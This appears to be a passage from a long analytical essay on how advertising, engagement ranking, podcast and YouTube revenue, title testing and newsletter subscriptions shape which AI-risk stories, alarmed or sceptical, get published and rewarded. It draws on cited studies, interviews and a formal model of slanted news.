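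The platform gathers posts that it could show a user. For each post, a model estimates how likely the user is to take certain actions, such as liking it, replying or watching a video. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten of these actions, one of which was lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, which reflects how much it values the action, and adds up the results:

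score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Posts with the highest scores go to the top. The platform then records what the user does and uses this to improve its predictions.

Suppose a ranking formula gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A careful explanation of AI safety testing has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so its score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A post that calls extinction warnings a scam has a 2% chance of each, so its score is 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22. The second post ranks higher even though it is less likely to get a like, because the formula gives angry replies the same weight as grateful ones.

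Researchers find out what such a system promotes by comparing its choices with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for 806 Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets from each user's two feeds, mixed them together and asked the user about each one.

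Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed. The increases for anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22) were about half as large. Among political tweets, the increase in anger was 0.75. Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed. Engagement is therefore a poor guide to what people say they want, at least in politics.

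Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, which may be a drawback of giving people what they ask for.

Two larger experiments changed what people saw for weeks at a time. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes one by William Brady and colleagues, who built their own feeds for 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement-based ranking increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. A third feed, designed to limit the influence of extreme users, reduced toxic content. After the election, people enjoyed the platform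 more with this feed than with the engagement-based one.

The other experiment took place on X (formerly Twitter) in 2023. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The algorithm made people use the site more, and it showed them 58% fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists and entertainers. A newspaper's frightening AI headline could therefore get less attention on X than a campaigner's angry comment about the same story.

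None of these audits examined AI news specifically. If their findings apply to it, ranking boosts angry arguments about extinction more than expressions of fear, since anger got the biggest boost. That can benefit people who dismiss the warning as much as people who issue it.

### Do these results apply to AI stories?

A general bias towards negative news is a reason to expect gloomy coverage of AI, but not to expect more coverage of extinction than of nearer harms. An editor could use the same verb in "AI Could Wipe Out Humanity", "AI Is Wiping Out Junior Jobs" and "AI Crash Could Wipe Out Your Pension". Even a columnist who dismisses the whole subject can use negative wording by calling the warnings "dangerous nonsense". If anything, the Upworthy results suggest an advantage for stories about jobs and markets, because negative words helped most in stories about government and the economy.

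Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches technology coverage and criticizes AI-risk groups, collected three reports of how widely AI stories were read in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. In mid-2023, Steve Rose of The Guardian wrote that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth said an essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, described a New York Times article about the company's Bing chatbot as one of the most-read in the newspaper's history.

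The fivefold difference is far larger than any effect of a single word, and it is the best evidence here that catastrophe attracts readers. But it comes from only two articles, which may also have differed in their headlines and in how prominently the newspaper displayed them. The comparison is also between catastrophe and good news, so it doesn't show whether extinction attracts more readers than job losses.

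The Bing story, headlined "Bing’s Chatbot Drew Me In and Creeped Me Out", became known as the story of a chatbot that tried to break up the reporter's marriage. It was disturbing, but it was also personal and strange, and it was not about extinction. Its headline used the word "me", which did well in the Upworthy tests.

A better test would randomly assign readers to see an extinction headline, a job-loss headline or a dismissive one on the same AI article. That would measure only the effect of the headlines. To compare the stories themselves, a publisher would have to give different articles equally prominent positions and repeat the test many times.

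### Why AI journalists think the tone is extreme

Weiss-Blatt also asked several AI journalists why coverage of AI has been so much more extreme than coverage of social media. In answers published by Freethink, some pointed to the audience. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker said that people naturally pay more attention to threats. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, was not surprised that negative scenarios get more clicks, but added that one of the main purposes of news is to hold people accountable, which praising a company for its AI does not do.

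Other answers had little to do with clicks. Hutson thought AI differs from social media because it may come to act on its own, whereas social media is "still just people being people". Karen Hao, then at The Wall Street Journal, said that AI's implications are more extreme and that long-term fears grow out of harms people can already see. Will Knight of WIRED stressed how little anyone knows about where the technology is going. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed a lifetime of science fiction, which has taught audiences to expect machines to take over.

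Weiss-Blatt also quotes a 2024 essay by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who argued that shallow or sensational technology stories cost less to produce and often attract more readers. The lower cost can make such a story worth running even if it gets no more clicks than a more expensive one.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and we cannot tell from interviews how much each one matters. But a constant human taste for bad news cannot fully explain coverage that has changed so much. Weiss-Blatt describes a flood of doomsday stories in 2023, followed by a shift towards treating AI as an opportunity. CARMA's figures show negative coverage rising again in early 2026, mostly for reasons other than extinction. Fewer than 3% of AI articles between 2022 and 2024 mentioned extinction, which would be hard to explain if fear of it reliably drew the most readers and editors chose stories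 only for clicks.

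## Which AI stories pay for podcasts and YouTube shows?

The AI stories that pay best on podcasts and YouTube are probably those that attract a large audience and keep it for an hour or more. Published advertising rates don't depend on whether a guest predicts human extinction or ridicules the idea. Alarm makes for striking titles and clips, but shows that dismiss the danger often use similar titles. There seem to be no published figures on which kind of episode earns more.

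### What a million views is worth

YouTube pays creators 55% of the net revenue from ads on their ordinary videos. It allows mid-video ad breaks only in videos that last at least eight minutes, so longer videos can carry more ads.

In an online discussion of AI safety videos, one creator reported earning about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one. The other figures in the table are derived from those two.

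| | 10-minute video | 40-minute video |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per thousand views | $4 | $7 |
| Revenue from a million views | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| Revenue per minute of video, at a million views | $400 | $175 |
| Views needed to earn $7,000 | 1.75 million | 1 million |

The longer video earns 75% more per view, but less than half as much for each minute the creator has to fill. Longer videos therefore pay best when extra minutes are cheap to produce. Every minute of a scripted documentary needs research, writing and pictures, while an interviewer can get another half hour by asking a few more questions. This favours subjects that people can talk about almost indefinitely, such as the end of the world.

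These figures come from two videos by one creator, who put the usual range at $3 to $10. The same creator estimated that very short videos earn 10 to 100 times less per view, which would put the revenue from a million views at $40 to $700. From February 2027, YouTube will share revenue from Shorts, its short videos, only with creators who have had 10 million qualifying views in the past 90 days. For most shows, a clip is worth making mainly as an advertisement for the full episode.

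### Ads read by the host

The same creator estimates that sponsors who pay creators directly to promote a product usually pay five to ten times as much per view. That would be roughly $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views.

On podcasts, hosts often read these ads aloud. Libsyn's *Podcast Advertising Rates*, a price guide from a podcast company, puts the average for a 60-second host-read ad at $24 to $26 per thousand downloads. Ads that software inserts into many shows at once cost $12 to $15. At $25 per thousand, one host-read ad in an episode with a million downloads would cost the advertiser $25,000.

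Ad rates also depend on the type of show. Business podcasts charge $30 per thousand downloads, technology podcasts $26, and science and comedy podcasts $23. At a million downloads, the same interview with an AI researcher would bring in $7,000 more per ad on a business show than on a comedy show.

Long episodes have room for more of these ads. Podcasts that also appear on YouTube have an ad load of 8.34%, according to Magellan AI, a research firm whose figures were reported by the trade publication Communicate. If that is the share of running time, a two-hour episode has about ten minutes of ads and a half-hour episode has about two and a half.

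IAB and PwC's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026) puts US podcast advertising at $2.9 billion in 2025, up 17.6% in a year but still only about 1% of internet advertising. The figure uses the traditional audio definition of a podcast, although about 71% of American podcast creators now make video versions too. Forrester's *Podcasts Go From Niche Audio Format To Media Powerhouse* reports that people watched 700 million hours of YouTube podcasts on TV sets in one month, 75% more than a year earlier.

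### Four hundred tests per episode

Shows earn this money only if people open the episode. Steven Bartlett hosts The Diary Of A CEO, a British interview show that had about 50 million monthly listeners at the end of 2024. In Podcast Business Journal's *Steven Bartlett*, a 2024 conference interview, he estimated that his team tests each episode in 400 ways before release. A thousand people watch it beforehand while their laptop cameras record when they look away, and editors use the results to hold viewers' attention. Bartlett thinks of ten clips from an episode as ten "front doors" into it.

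Bartlett also has a trackpad under the table, which he presses when a guest says something interesting. His team runs those sentences as Facebook ads and uses the best performers in titles and thumbnails, according to B&T's *The Diary Of A CEO Host Steven Bartlett Reveals the “1% Move”*. Bartlett credits this with raising the ads' click rate from 1–2% to 20%. Growing Viral's *Grace Andrews*, a newsletter profile of his former marketer, describes the team drafting 20 to 100 titles for a video. A guest's most frightening sentence can end up in the title because strangers on Facebook clicked on it, even if it was a small part of the conversation.

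Some of the gains are tiny. Bartlett said that ending a title with an exclamation mark brings 0.2% more click-through. If he meant a relative increase, an episode with a million views would gain 2,000, worth $14 at $7 per thousand. If he meant 0.2 percentage points, and the click-through rate started at 5% (an invented figure), it would gain 40,000 views, worth $280. He also said he had seen a 1,900% difference in clicks, or twentyfold, because of something like a wrong title or thumbnail. Such a difference could decide whether an episode makes money, but Bartlett did not say how often it happens or whether the titles that got more clicks were frightening.

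Matt Lakajev, who runs a business for online creators, thinks that endlessly testing titles leads to fear. In *From credibility to clickbait* (Lee, 2026), he argues that anyone who does this will end up with "World War III or porn". He complains that The Diary Of A CEO packaged one guest as announcing a world war when the guest was not really saying that. This is one consultant's opinion, and he offers no test data.

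Facebook ads reward clicks, but YouTube's *A/B test titles & thumbnails* explains that YouTube's test picks the version with the highest watch time. A title that promises catastrophe should do badly in that test if viewers feel cheated and leave, but it can do very well if the guest spends an hour on catastrophe.

Channels also test thumbnails for reasons other than advertising revenue. AI in Context, a YouTube channel about AI and its risks, belongs to the non-profit 80,000 Hours, and its staff make dozens of thumbnails for each video. In *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, they report that at least two of their three winning designs came after the video was out. They recommend large text and, to their surprise, graphs, but their list of lessons doesn't include fear.

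### A story, a number and few interruptions

A two-hour interview needs a guest who can hold attention and a title short enough to read at a glance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the future of AI, met both needs when he appeared on Bartlett's show, The Diary Of A CEO, in July 2026. The description of the episode, *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), begins with how he "walked away from $2 million rather than stay silent".

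The personal story is useful to listeners as well as to the show. Most listeners cannot judge a technical argument about AI, but they can see that a person who gives up $2 million probably means what he says. Sincere people can still be wrong, and a preference for such stories favours people who left a company dramatically over equally knowledgeable people who never had a reason to leave.

The title gives a 70% chance of AI "Going Horribly Wrong". In the first sentence of the description, 70% is the chance of human extinction, and in a later bullet point it is the upper end of his odds of "catastrophe". These are different claims, since a catastrophe could leave billions of people alive, but there is no room in a thumbnail to define the outcome behind the percentage.

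The choice of guest can also make numbers misleading. Suppose nine researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% and a tenth puts it at 70%. Their average is 11.5%. A show that invites only the tenth will leave its audience with 70%, even if the interview is honest. The show would then be amplifying the risk relative to expert opinion.

The Kokotajlo episode covers much more than extinction. The chapter on the odds of extinction lasts under seven minutes, while three chapters on jobs, skills that will still matter and finding purpose without work total more than 24 minutes. Chapter headings are only a rough guide, though, and several other chapters deal with losing control of AI. Bartlett's team did the opposite with Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist who warns that AI could develop goals people can't control, by putting jobs in the title. The title of The Diary Of CEO's *Creator of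 AI* (2025) also includes the warning that certain jobs "Won't Exist in 24 Months". The team seems to use whichever threat makes the better title.

Interviewers have several reasons not to argue with their guests. Guests who expect hostility may refuse to come, few hosts know enough to dispute a forecast about AI, and constant objections can spoil a good story. In the two-hour Kokotajlo episode, the chapter on whether experts are overreacting lasts less than two minutes. But Bartlett sometimes pushes back. He opens The Diary Of A CEO's *AI Whistleblower*, an interview with a critic of the AI companies, by playing devil's advocate for the companies' view, and the guest flatly disagrees.

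Hosts who go along with their guests can favour one side of the AI debate in one episode and the other side in a later one. Joe Rogan, whose podcast is even bigger than Bartlett's, interviewed the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed the Biden administration's approach to regulating AI. One listener thought Rogan agreed with Andreessen. In 2025 the same listener heard Rogan react with dismay to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. This is only one listener's impression, and Rogan may simply have changed his mind.

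### How small is the guest circuit?

Shows have good reasons to invite people who have already been on other shows. Well-known guests bring their own audiences, and their earlier interviews make them easier to prepare for. Bartlett's researchers, for instance, give him a 20-to-30-page document that draws on a guest's previous appearances.

The best data on this come from *Most Top-Ranked Podcasts Bring On Guests* (Stocking and Odabaş, 2024), a Pew Research Center study of 24,004 episodes of 434 leading American podcasts from 2022. The episodes featured 7,212 guests, who made 10,996 appearances. The 22% of guests who appeared more than once accounted for 49% of appearances.

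That makes the circuit look smaller than it is, because some of these people were regulars on a single show. The 12% of guests who appeared on more than one podcast made 28% of all appearances. Only 16 people went on six or more shows, and they made about 1% of appearances, although 14 of them went on Rogan's. Most of the study also covers the months before ChatGPT, and it does not separate out guests who talked about AI. There are presumably fewer people who can talk about extinction for two hours than there are comedians and sports commentators, so AI appearances may be concentrated among fewer guests.

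### Alarm and scepticism on real shows

Some shows are built around the risk itself. On *Doom Debates*, Liron Shapira asks guests for their "P(Doom)", the probability that AI will bring about disaster. His stated mission is to make the public aware of "imminent extinction" from advanced AI, and he asks listeners for subscriptions and donations. Yet his guests include people who disagree with him, and that disagreement is the selling point of one episode, "His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%". In it Shapira, who puts the figure at 50%, argues with the guest for almost two and a half hours.

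Shows that dismiss the danger need listeners just as much. In March 2026 the comedian Adam Conover interviewed Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, on his show *Factually!* The description of the episode, *Debunking AI's "Existential Risk" with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor* (2026), opens with the question of whether AI will "obliterate all of humanity" and ends with appeals to support the show on Patreon and see Conover on tour. Both men had been on the show before, so sceptics get repeat invitations too.

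Other hosts use the extinction question to appeal to listeners' doubt or curiosity. Fox News Radio's *They Say AI Could Destroy Humanity. Are They Lying?* (2026) raised the possibility that AI leaders were issuing warnings to consolidate control. Three days later, The Bobby Bones Show, a general entertainment programme, asked much the same thing in *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?* (2026).

Scepticism can be as emotional as alarm. Ed Zitron hosts Better Offline, a podcast from the American broadcaster iHeart. In *No, Something Big Isn't Coming* (Zitron, 2026), he spends a seven-minute monologue attacking a startup founder's viral essay about AI. He calls himself "furious" and "disgusted", and tells journalists who shared the essay to be ashamed. The recording begins and ends with advertisements.

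Zitron's monologue depended on somebody else's alarming essay. Adam Becker's podcast, Dreaming Against The Machine, also relied on other people's warnings in September 2026. In *The Myth of AI Doom, with Cal Newport* (2026), Becker and Newport, a computer scientist with his own sceptical series called "AI Reality Check", discussed the "resurgent claims of AI doom in the news". A burst of warnings gives sceptical shows material, so they may gain from the stories they deplore.

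### What nobody has measured

An obvious test would be to compare views of alarming and sceptical episodes of the same show, but nobody appears to have published a sizeable comparison, and a few pairs would prove little. Bartlett's interviews with Kokotajlo and with the critic of the AI companies conflict on some points, but both titles advertise a whistleblower. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, might have drawn many viewers to The Diary Of A CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025) whatever he talked about. YouTube's public view counts leave out audio downloads and favour older episodes, which have had longer to collect views.

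Large studies of what people say about AI on podcasts are rare. *Method, Mind, and Morality* describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse in general as still relatively small. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) found a mixture of fascination and anxiety in the titles and other metadata of 157 YouTube videos, but did not use transcripts.

The main exception is *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; updated September 2026). It used language models to analyse transcripts of almost every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from 2018 to March 2026, and extracted 1,943 conclusions that guests reached about the risks and effects of AI. About 11% of these (209) concerned existential risk. That is higher than the 7.2% of harm-reporting news articles that raised the subject in the 27-country study, though one figure counts conclusions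 and the other counts articles.

Fridman's guests leaned slightly towards pessimism. Of the 209 conclusions, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Guests were less pessimistic about employment, where 36 of 120 conclusions were pessimistic. Guests from industry were less likely to be pessimistic about AI risks in general, so the balance on any show depends partly on how many of them it invites. Fridman is an AI researcher by background, and his long technical interviews may not resemble those of other shows.

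The study can't show whether hosts contradict their guests, because Koçak and colleagues left out Fridman's side of the conversation. It also has no data on views or revenue. To connect what guests say with what episodes earn, researchers would have to choose a list of shows before looking at their AI episodes. They would then time how long each episode spends on extinction, nearer harms and dismissals of the risk, compare those times with the episode's title, and note each time the host disputes a claim.

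Software could do some of this work, but not reliably. *Listening Between the Lines* (2025) used a small language model to sort about 6,000 podcast excerpts into six frames: social, health, legal, financial, security and moral. The model was not consistently accurate, and those frames would not separate extinction from, say, cyberattacks.

To allow for differences in size between shows, researchers could divide an episode's views by what is normal for that show:

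relative audience = views in the first 30 days ÷ the show's median for the same period

An episode with 3 million views on a show with a median of 2 million would score 1.5. Comparing episodes in which the same guest discusses different subjects would help separate the effect of the subject from that of the guest's fame. Working out profit would still require the shows' private figures for sponsorship income, merchandise sales and production costs.

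## Which AI stories pay for newsletters and subscription publications?

Subscriptions reward AI stories that a fairly small group of readers will keep paying for. Economic theory suggests that this divides publications into those alarmed about AI and those scornful of the alarm, and AI newsletters roughly fit this pattern. But at least one of the best-known newsletter writers held much the same views long before he had subscribers. And in the closest study of a large newspaper, divisive articles held readers' attention without selling subscriptions.

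### What a thousand subscribers are worth

The newsletter platform Substack has passed five million paid subscriptions, according to Stripe, which processes its payments. Substack keeps 10% of what readers pay, and payment processing takes another 3.6% plus 30 cents per transaction, according to *Substack for Course Creators* (Crystal, 2026). The table shows what a writer with 1,000 subscribers at $10 a month would keep, and how many views would earn the same at $7 per thousand, the rate one YouTube creator reported for a long video.

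| | Income per year | Equivalent views |
|---|---|---|
| What readers pay | $120,000 | 17.1 million |
| After Substack's 10% | $108,000 | 15.4 million |
| After payment fees as well | About $100,000 | 14.3 million |

Each subscriber is therefore worth about $100 a year, about as much as 14,300 views at $7 per thousand. At that rate, a post about human extinction that drew 100,000 views from strangers would earn $700. If it also irritated eight subscribers into cancelling, the writer would lose $800 a year.

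New readers still matter to subscription publications because some of them become paying subscribers. Sacra's *Substack Fee Scales With Success* reports that Technically, a technology newsletter, had about 49,000 subscribers in April 2023, of whom about 2,000 paid. At that rate of 4%, a free post that brings in 1,000 new readers would eventually add 40 paying ones, worth about $4,000 a year. A writer who depends on subscriptions therefore has a reason to publish a striking post, as long as the readers it attracts are likely to stay.

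A few writers earn a great deal. In 2021, Stratechery's *Sovereign Writers and Substack* quoted an estimate that the political writer Matthew Yglesias's 9,800 paying subscribers might bring in $860,000 a year. That is about $88 per subscriber, close to the $90 average implied by the mid-2025 estimates in Sacra's *Substack's 10% Fee Penalizes Success*. Garbage Day, a newsletter with more than 100,000 readers, reports nearly $1 million in annual revenue, though that includes advertising, live events, partnerships and consulting as well as subscriptions.

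### A model of slanted news

When Andrew Potter became a newspaper editor, he found that advertisers wanted his audience and hardly cared about the content, while subscribers complained "endlessly", he writes in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Bias in Advertising vs Subscription Driven Media* (2018). As a student journalist, he had learned that advertisers were the biggest threat to an independent press.

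If some news annoys readers that much, a publication can make money by giving them less of it. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) turns this idea into a mathematical model. A newspaper receives facts, d, adds a slant, s, and publishes the news n = d + s. Newspapers in the model slant by leaving facts out, never by inventing them. For example, when unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one paper can run the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quote a gloomy economist and omit the earlier rate. Another can run "Turnaround in Sight", quote a cheerful strategist and report only that the rate inched up by 0.2 points.

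A reader who already believes b, and who pays a price P for the paper, gets this much satisfaction from it:

utility = u − c × s² − k × (n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic value of reading a newspaper, c is how much the reader dislikes slant, and k is how much the reader dislikes being contradicted. Because of the squares, a flat contradiction costs the reader far more than a mild one. Someone who doesn't buy the paper gets zero. The slant that suits a reader best is:

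s = k ÷ (c + k) × (b − d)

The reader's favourite version of the news is an average of the facts and what the reader already believed. If k is zero, the reader wants only the facts.

To see what newspapers do in the model, suppose beliefs about AI range from −4 (the danger is imaginary) to 4 (AI will probably kill everyone), this week's facts support a 2, and readers dislike slant and contradiction equally.

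| Readers | Newspapers | Belief they slant towards | News they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want only facts | One or two | None | 2 |
| All believe 4 | One or two | 4 | 3 |
| Spread evenly from −4 to 4 | One | 0 | 1 |
| Spread evenly from −4 to 4 | Two | −6 and 6 | −2 and 4 |

When readers all share the same belief, adding a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't improve accuracy, since both papers slant towards that belief. When readers disagree, a single newspaper slants towards the average belief, unless opinions are so far apart that it is more profitable to give up some readers. Two newspapers slant in opposite directions, each towards a point 1.5 times as far from the centre as its most extreme readers.

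When a newspaper moves outwards, it loses some readers in the middle, but both papers can then charge more because fewer people would switch to the rival to save a little money. The papers go that far because, up to that point, the higher price is worth more than the lost readers.

Mullainathan and Shleifer found that somebody who reads both newspapers can still fill in the facts that each leaves out, and ends up better informed than if there had been only one, more moderate newspaper.

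### Sorting AI newsletters into camps

Applied to AI, the model predicts that publications will split into camps as long as readers disagree about the danger. It predicts that publications in general will drift towards warning of extinction only if nearly all readers come to fear it, in which case competition would not stop the drift.

Some critics of subscription journalism make a similar prediction without using mathematics. City Journal's *How the Media Polarized Us* argues that newspapers came to depend on their most vocal readers when they replaced advertising income with digital subscriptions. Interfluidity's *Writing as a public good* argues that people will "fund their clique's warriors", so provocative partisan writing is an obvious way to win subscribers.

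Newsletters about AI cover most of the range. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks catastrophic and existential risk is an important subject, publishes about five posts a week on Don't Worry About the Vase, including a long roundup of AI news. All of it is free, and paying subscribers get nothing extra. He asks people not to pay unless they want to give him money and can afford it. He also consults for $1,000 an hour. Reletter's directory listing, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, puts his paying readers in the "hundreds", which seems to be the only published figure. If 500 of them each paid $100 a year (both figures are invented), they would bring in as much before fees as 50 hours of consulting.

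Ed Zitron, whose podcast sells advertising, also writes Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter that treats AI as a financial bubble. Its *2025 a retrospective* reports that he had about 88,500 subscribers at the end of 2025 and wanted 150,000 by the end of 2026. During 2025 he launched a premium edition that costs $7 a month or $70 a year and usually runs between 5,000 and 15,000 words a week. He did not say how many people pay for it. If 4% of his subscribers did, as at Technically, and all chose the annual price, he would receive about $248,000 a year before fees.

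Karl Bode rejects the alarm for different reasons. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) calls the extinction stories of September 2026 a work of fiction that helped technology companies exaggerate what their software can do and let news outlets "chase clicks" without challenging the powerful. But Bode thinks the rushed adoption of AI could kill people on a large scale, and he lists pollution and harm to workers among the valid concerns. His article opens by asking for paid subscriptions, which he compares to buying him a coffee every month.

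Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, takes a middle position. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he puts the chance of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing", but considers biological dangers and AI-assisted cyberattacks on vital infrastructure well worth debating. He also thinks fear sells because it is the simplest story. He too asks readers to support his work by subscribing.

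These writers partly define themselves against each other. After Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer published "The phony comforts of AI skepticism", Zitron replied with "The Phony Comforts of AI Optimism". The extract on Bored Reading begins with a complaint about how Newton had described critics of AI. Sellers in the model behave this way when they move apart, but so do people who simply disagree.

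The model fits newsletters badly in other ways. Its sellers take extreme positions so that they can charge more, but Mowshowitz charges nothing and Zitron charges $7 a month, less than the $10 that Newton treats as typical. Readers can also subscribe to several newsletters, whereas in the model they buy one paper. Finally, the model places opinions along a single line, and opinions about AI differ in more ways than that. Bode and Lambert both reject extinction warnings and worry about other dangers, but Bode writes mainly about corporate power and Lambert mainly about how AI models are built.

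Subscriptions may also push newsletters towards the same topics, even when they disagree about them. Henry Farrell argues in Programmable Mutter's *Why this is not a paid newsletter* that reliance on paying readers pulls most writers towards "common obsessions on common topics". His own newsletter is free, and his university salary lets him publish a 4,000-word post that may drive readers away. If he is right, most AI newsletters will cover extinction when it is in the news, including those whose readers want to hear that the risk is nonsense.

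### Do readers really pay for agreement?

Everything in the model depends on k, the dislike of being contradicted. The fact that people read outlets they agree with doesn't establish that this dislike exists, because they may think those outlets are more accurate. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) separated the two explanations in *The Demand for News*, using experiments with more than 7,000 American voters.

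The researchers used two real articles from The Boston Herald about an official report on a higher minimum wage. The report estimated that the policy would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. One article mentioned both numbers, and the other mentioned only the lost jobs, an omission that suited Republicans. The researchers told each participant about one of the articles, then offered a free weekly newsletter of the Herald's economic coverage. A second experiment used a healthcare report and an omission that suited Democrats.

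| Voters | Sign-ups after balanced reporting | Change when the bias favoured the other side | Change when the bias favoured their own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | 18.1% | −8.6 points | −2.6 points (not significant) |
| Trump voters | 19.1% | −5.2 points | +0.5 points (not significant) |

(The sign-up rates come from the experiment in which the bias went against that group.)

Participants from both parties recognised that the one-sided reporting was less accurate, but it put them off much more when it went against their own side. Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy and agreement matter about equally. This supports the model's assumption about readers, but it also limits what a publication can gain by slanting, since bias towards the readers' own side deterred few sign-ups and brought no clear increase. On this evidence, an AI newsletter that leaves out inconvenient facts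 is more likely to avoid losing subscribers than to gain them. The newsletter in the experiments was free, though, and party loyalty is probably stronger than most people's opinions about AI.

Readers may not punish mistaken forecasts much either. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checks a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue then grew 22% in 2025, and Zitron's subscriber list grew about 80%. One bad prediction is weak evidence, since subscribers may not have heard it or may value his other work.

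### Opinions that came before the audience

Some newsletter writers held their opinions before they had subscribers, so subscriptions can't explain how they formed them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, criticises today's AI as unreliable in his newsletter, Marcus on AI. He was already arguing that neural networks had basic limitations in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, about two decades before he had newsletter subscribers. Mowshowitz's posts are all free, so readers who stop paying can still read everything, and he has less reason than most to write for the people who pay.

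Zitron's case is less clear. In *Thank You*, written at the end of 2024, he recalls that a year earlier he had 22,000 subscribers and did not feel confident writing about big technology companies, because he assumed he was missing something. He worked out his views in public over the next year, while the list grew to more than 49,000. Whenever he feared he had been too harsh, readers wrote to say they shared his frustration. Such replies could easily encourage a writer to be harsher next time, although Zitron may simply have become surer of his argument.

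His other income gives him the opposite incentive. Zitron runs a public relations firm, and Craggs (2026) reports in *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron*, a WIRED profile, that it does work for AI companies. If he adjusted his opinions to suit whoever paid him, that work would have given him a reason to be kinder about AI.

Subscription income can influence which opinions AI newsletters express even when every writer is sincere. Suppose 20 people with fixed opinions start AI newsletters, and five hold opinions that many readers will pay for. Those five can eventually write full time, while most of the others give up. No one has changed their mind, but the surviving newsletters reflect what readers wanted. To detect this effect, a researcher would need to follow newsletters that closed as well as those that succeeded. Writers who change their minds would be even more informative, because any resulting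 loss of subscribers would show how much income the old opinion had brought in.

### Large newspapers and specialist publications

A newsletter can prosper with a few thousand like-minded subscribers, but a national newspaper needs far more, and they will disagree with each other. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (Yan and Miller, 2026) studies how polarising articles affect such a readership, using 40 weeks of data from a major European newspaper in the late 2010s. The newspaper charged about $35 a month and let registered readers open ten free articles a month before asking them to subscribe.

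Yan and Miller used changes that individual readers did not control, because readers choose what to click and comparing those who read polarising articles with those who don't would prove little. In some weeks, editors published more polarising articles on the subjects a reader usually followed. A national election also affected readers in the newspaper's home country more than those in a neighbouring country who spoke the same language but could not vote in it.

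When editors supplied more articles with emotional, us-versus-them language, each extra click on one raised a reader's time on the site that week by about 11.6% but had no detectable effect on subscriptions. Readers opened more articles but did not come back on more days. Around the election, however, an extra click reduced the chance of subscribing that week by an estimated 1.6 percentage points and made existing subscribers more likely to cancel. Only 0.63% of non-subscribers signed up in a typical week, so the average reader's chance could not have fallen by that much. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Even at the cautious end of their estimates, Yan and Miller calculate that the lost subscription income was 59 to 176 times the advertising income from the extra click.

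The gap is so large because most subscribers renew. The median news brand keeps 71% of its annual subscribers each year, according to figures that Yan and Miller cite. If that rate applied here and stayed constant, the average subscriber would stay for 1 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 years, and pay roughly $1,450.

Yan and Miller also found little sign that readers wanted news that agreed with their views. Three measures of readers' political leanings made no difference to the results, and when the newspaper published more from the other side on the economy, globalisation or the environment, people read more of it. These findings conflict with the model and seem to conflict with the American experiments. But people who choose a newspaper known for covering every side may care less about agreement than the average voter. The newspaper was also the only national paper of record in its language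 area, which makes it more like the model's single seller, whose best strategy is to stay near the middle.

None of these articles was chosen for being about AI, and a warning of extinction need not be polarising in this sense. A calm article about a 10% risk has no enemy, unlike an attack on greedy AI executives or hysterical doomsayers. If the result applies to AI coverage, a large newspaper would gain little from either kind of attack beyond some extra page views, while a measured article about extinction might do no harm to subscriptions. Zitron, who says he combines financial analysis with "calling people scumbags", quadrupled his readership in two years, but he did not need to keep readers who like the people he insults.

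Specialist publications may have more reason to be accurate. Subscribers who use the news to invest or to choose software for an employer lose money if it is wrong, so they resemble the model's reader who wants only facts. They would probably pay more for a detailed account of an AI company's costs or a failed safety test than for another argument about whether humanity will survive. This is a guess from the theory, because there seems to be no published comparison of how many specialist subscriptions different AI stories sell.

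### Either side of the paywall

There is very little evidence on whether paywalled coverage of AI differs from free coverage. The large counts of AI news are missing many paywalled articles, so they can't be used to compare the two. Subscription outlets also differ from one another. The Wall Street Journal is more positive about AI than The Washington Post, which could reflect the Journal's business readership, as the model would predict, or just different editors.

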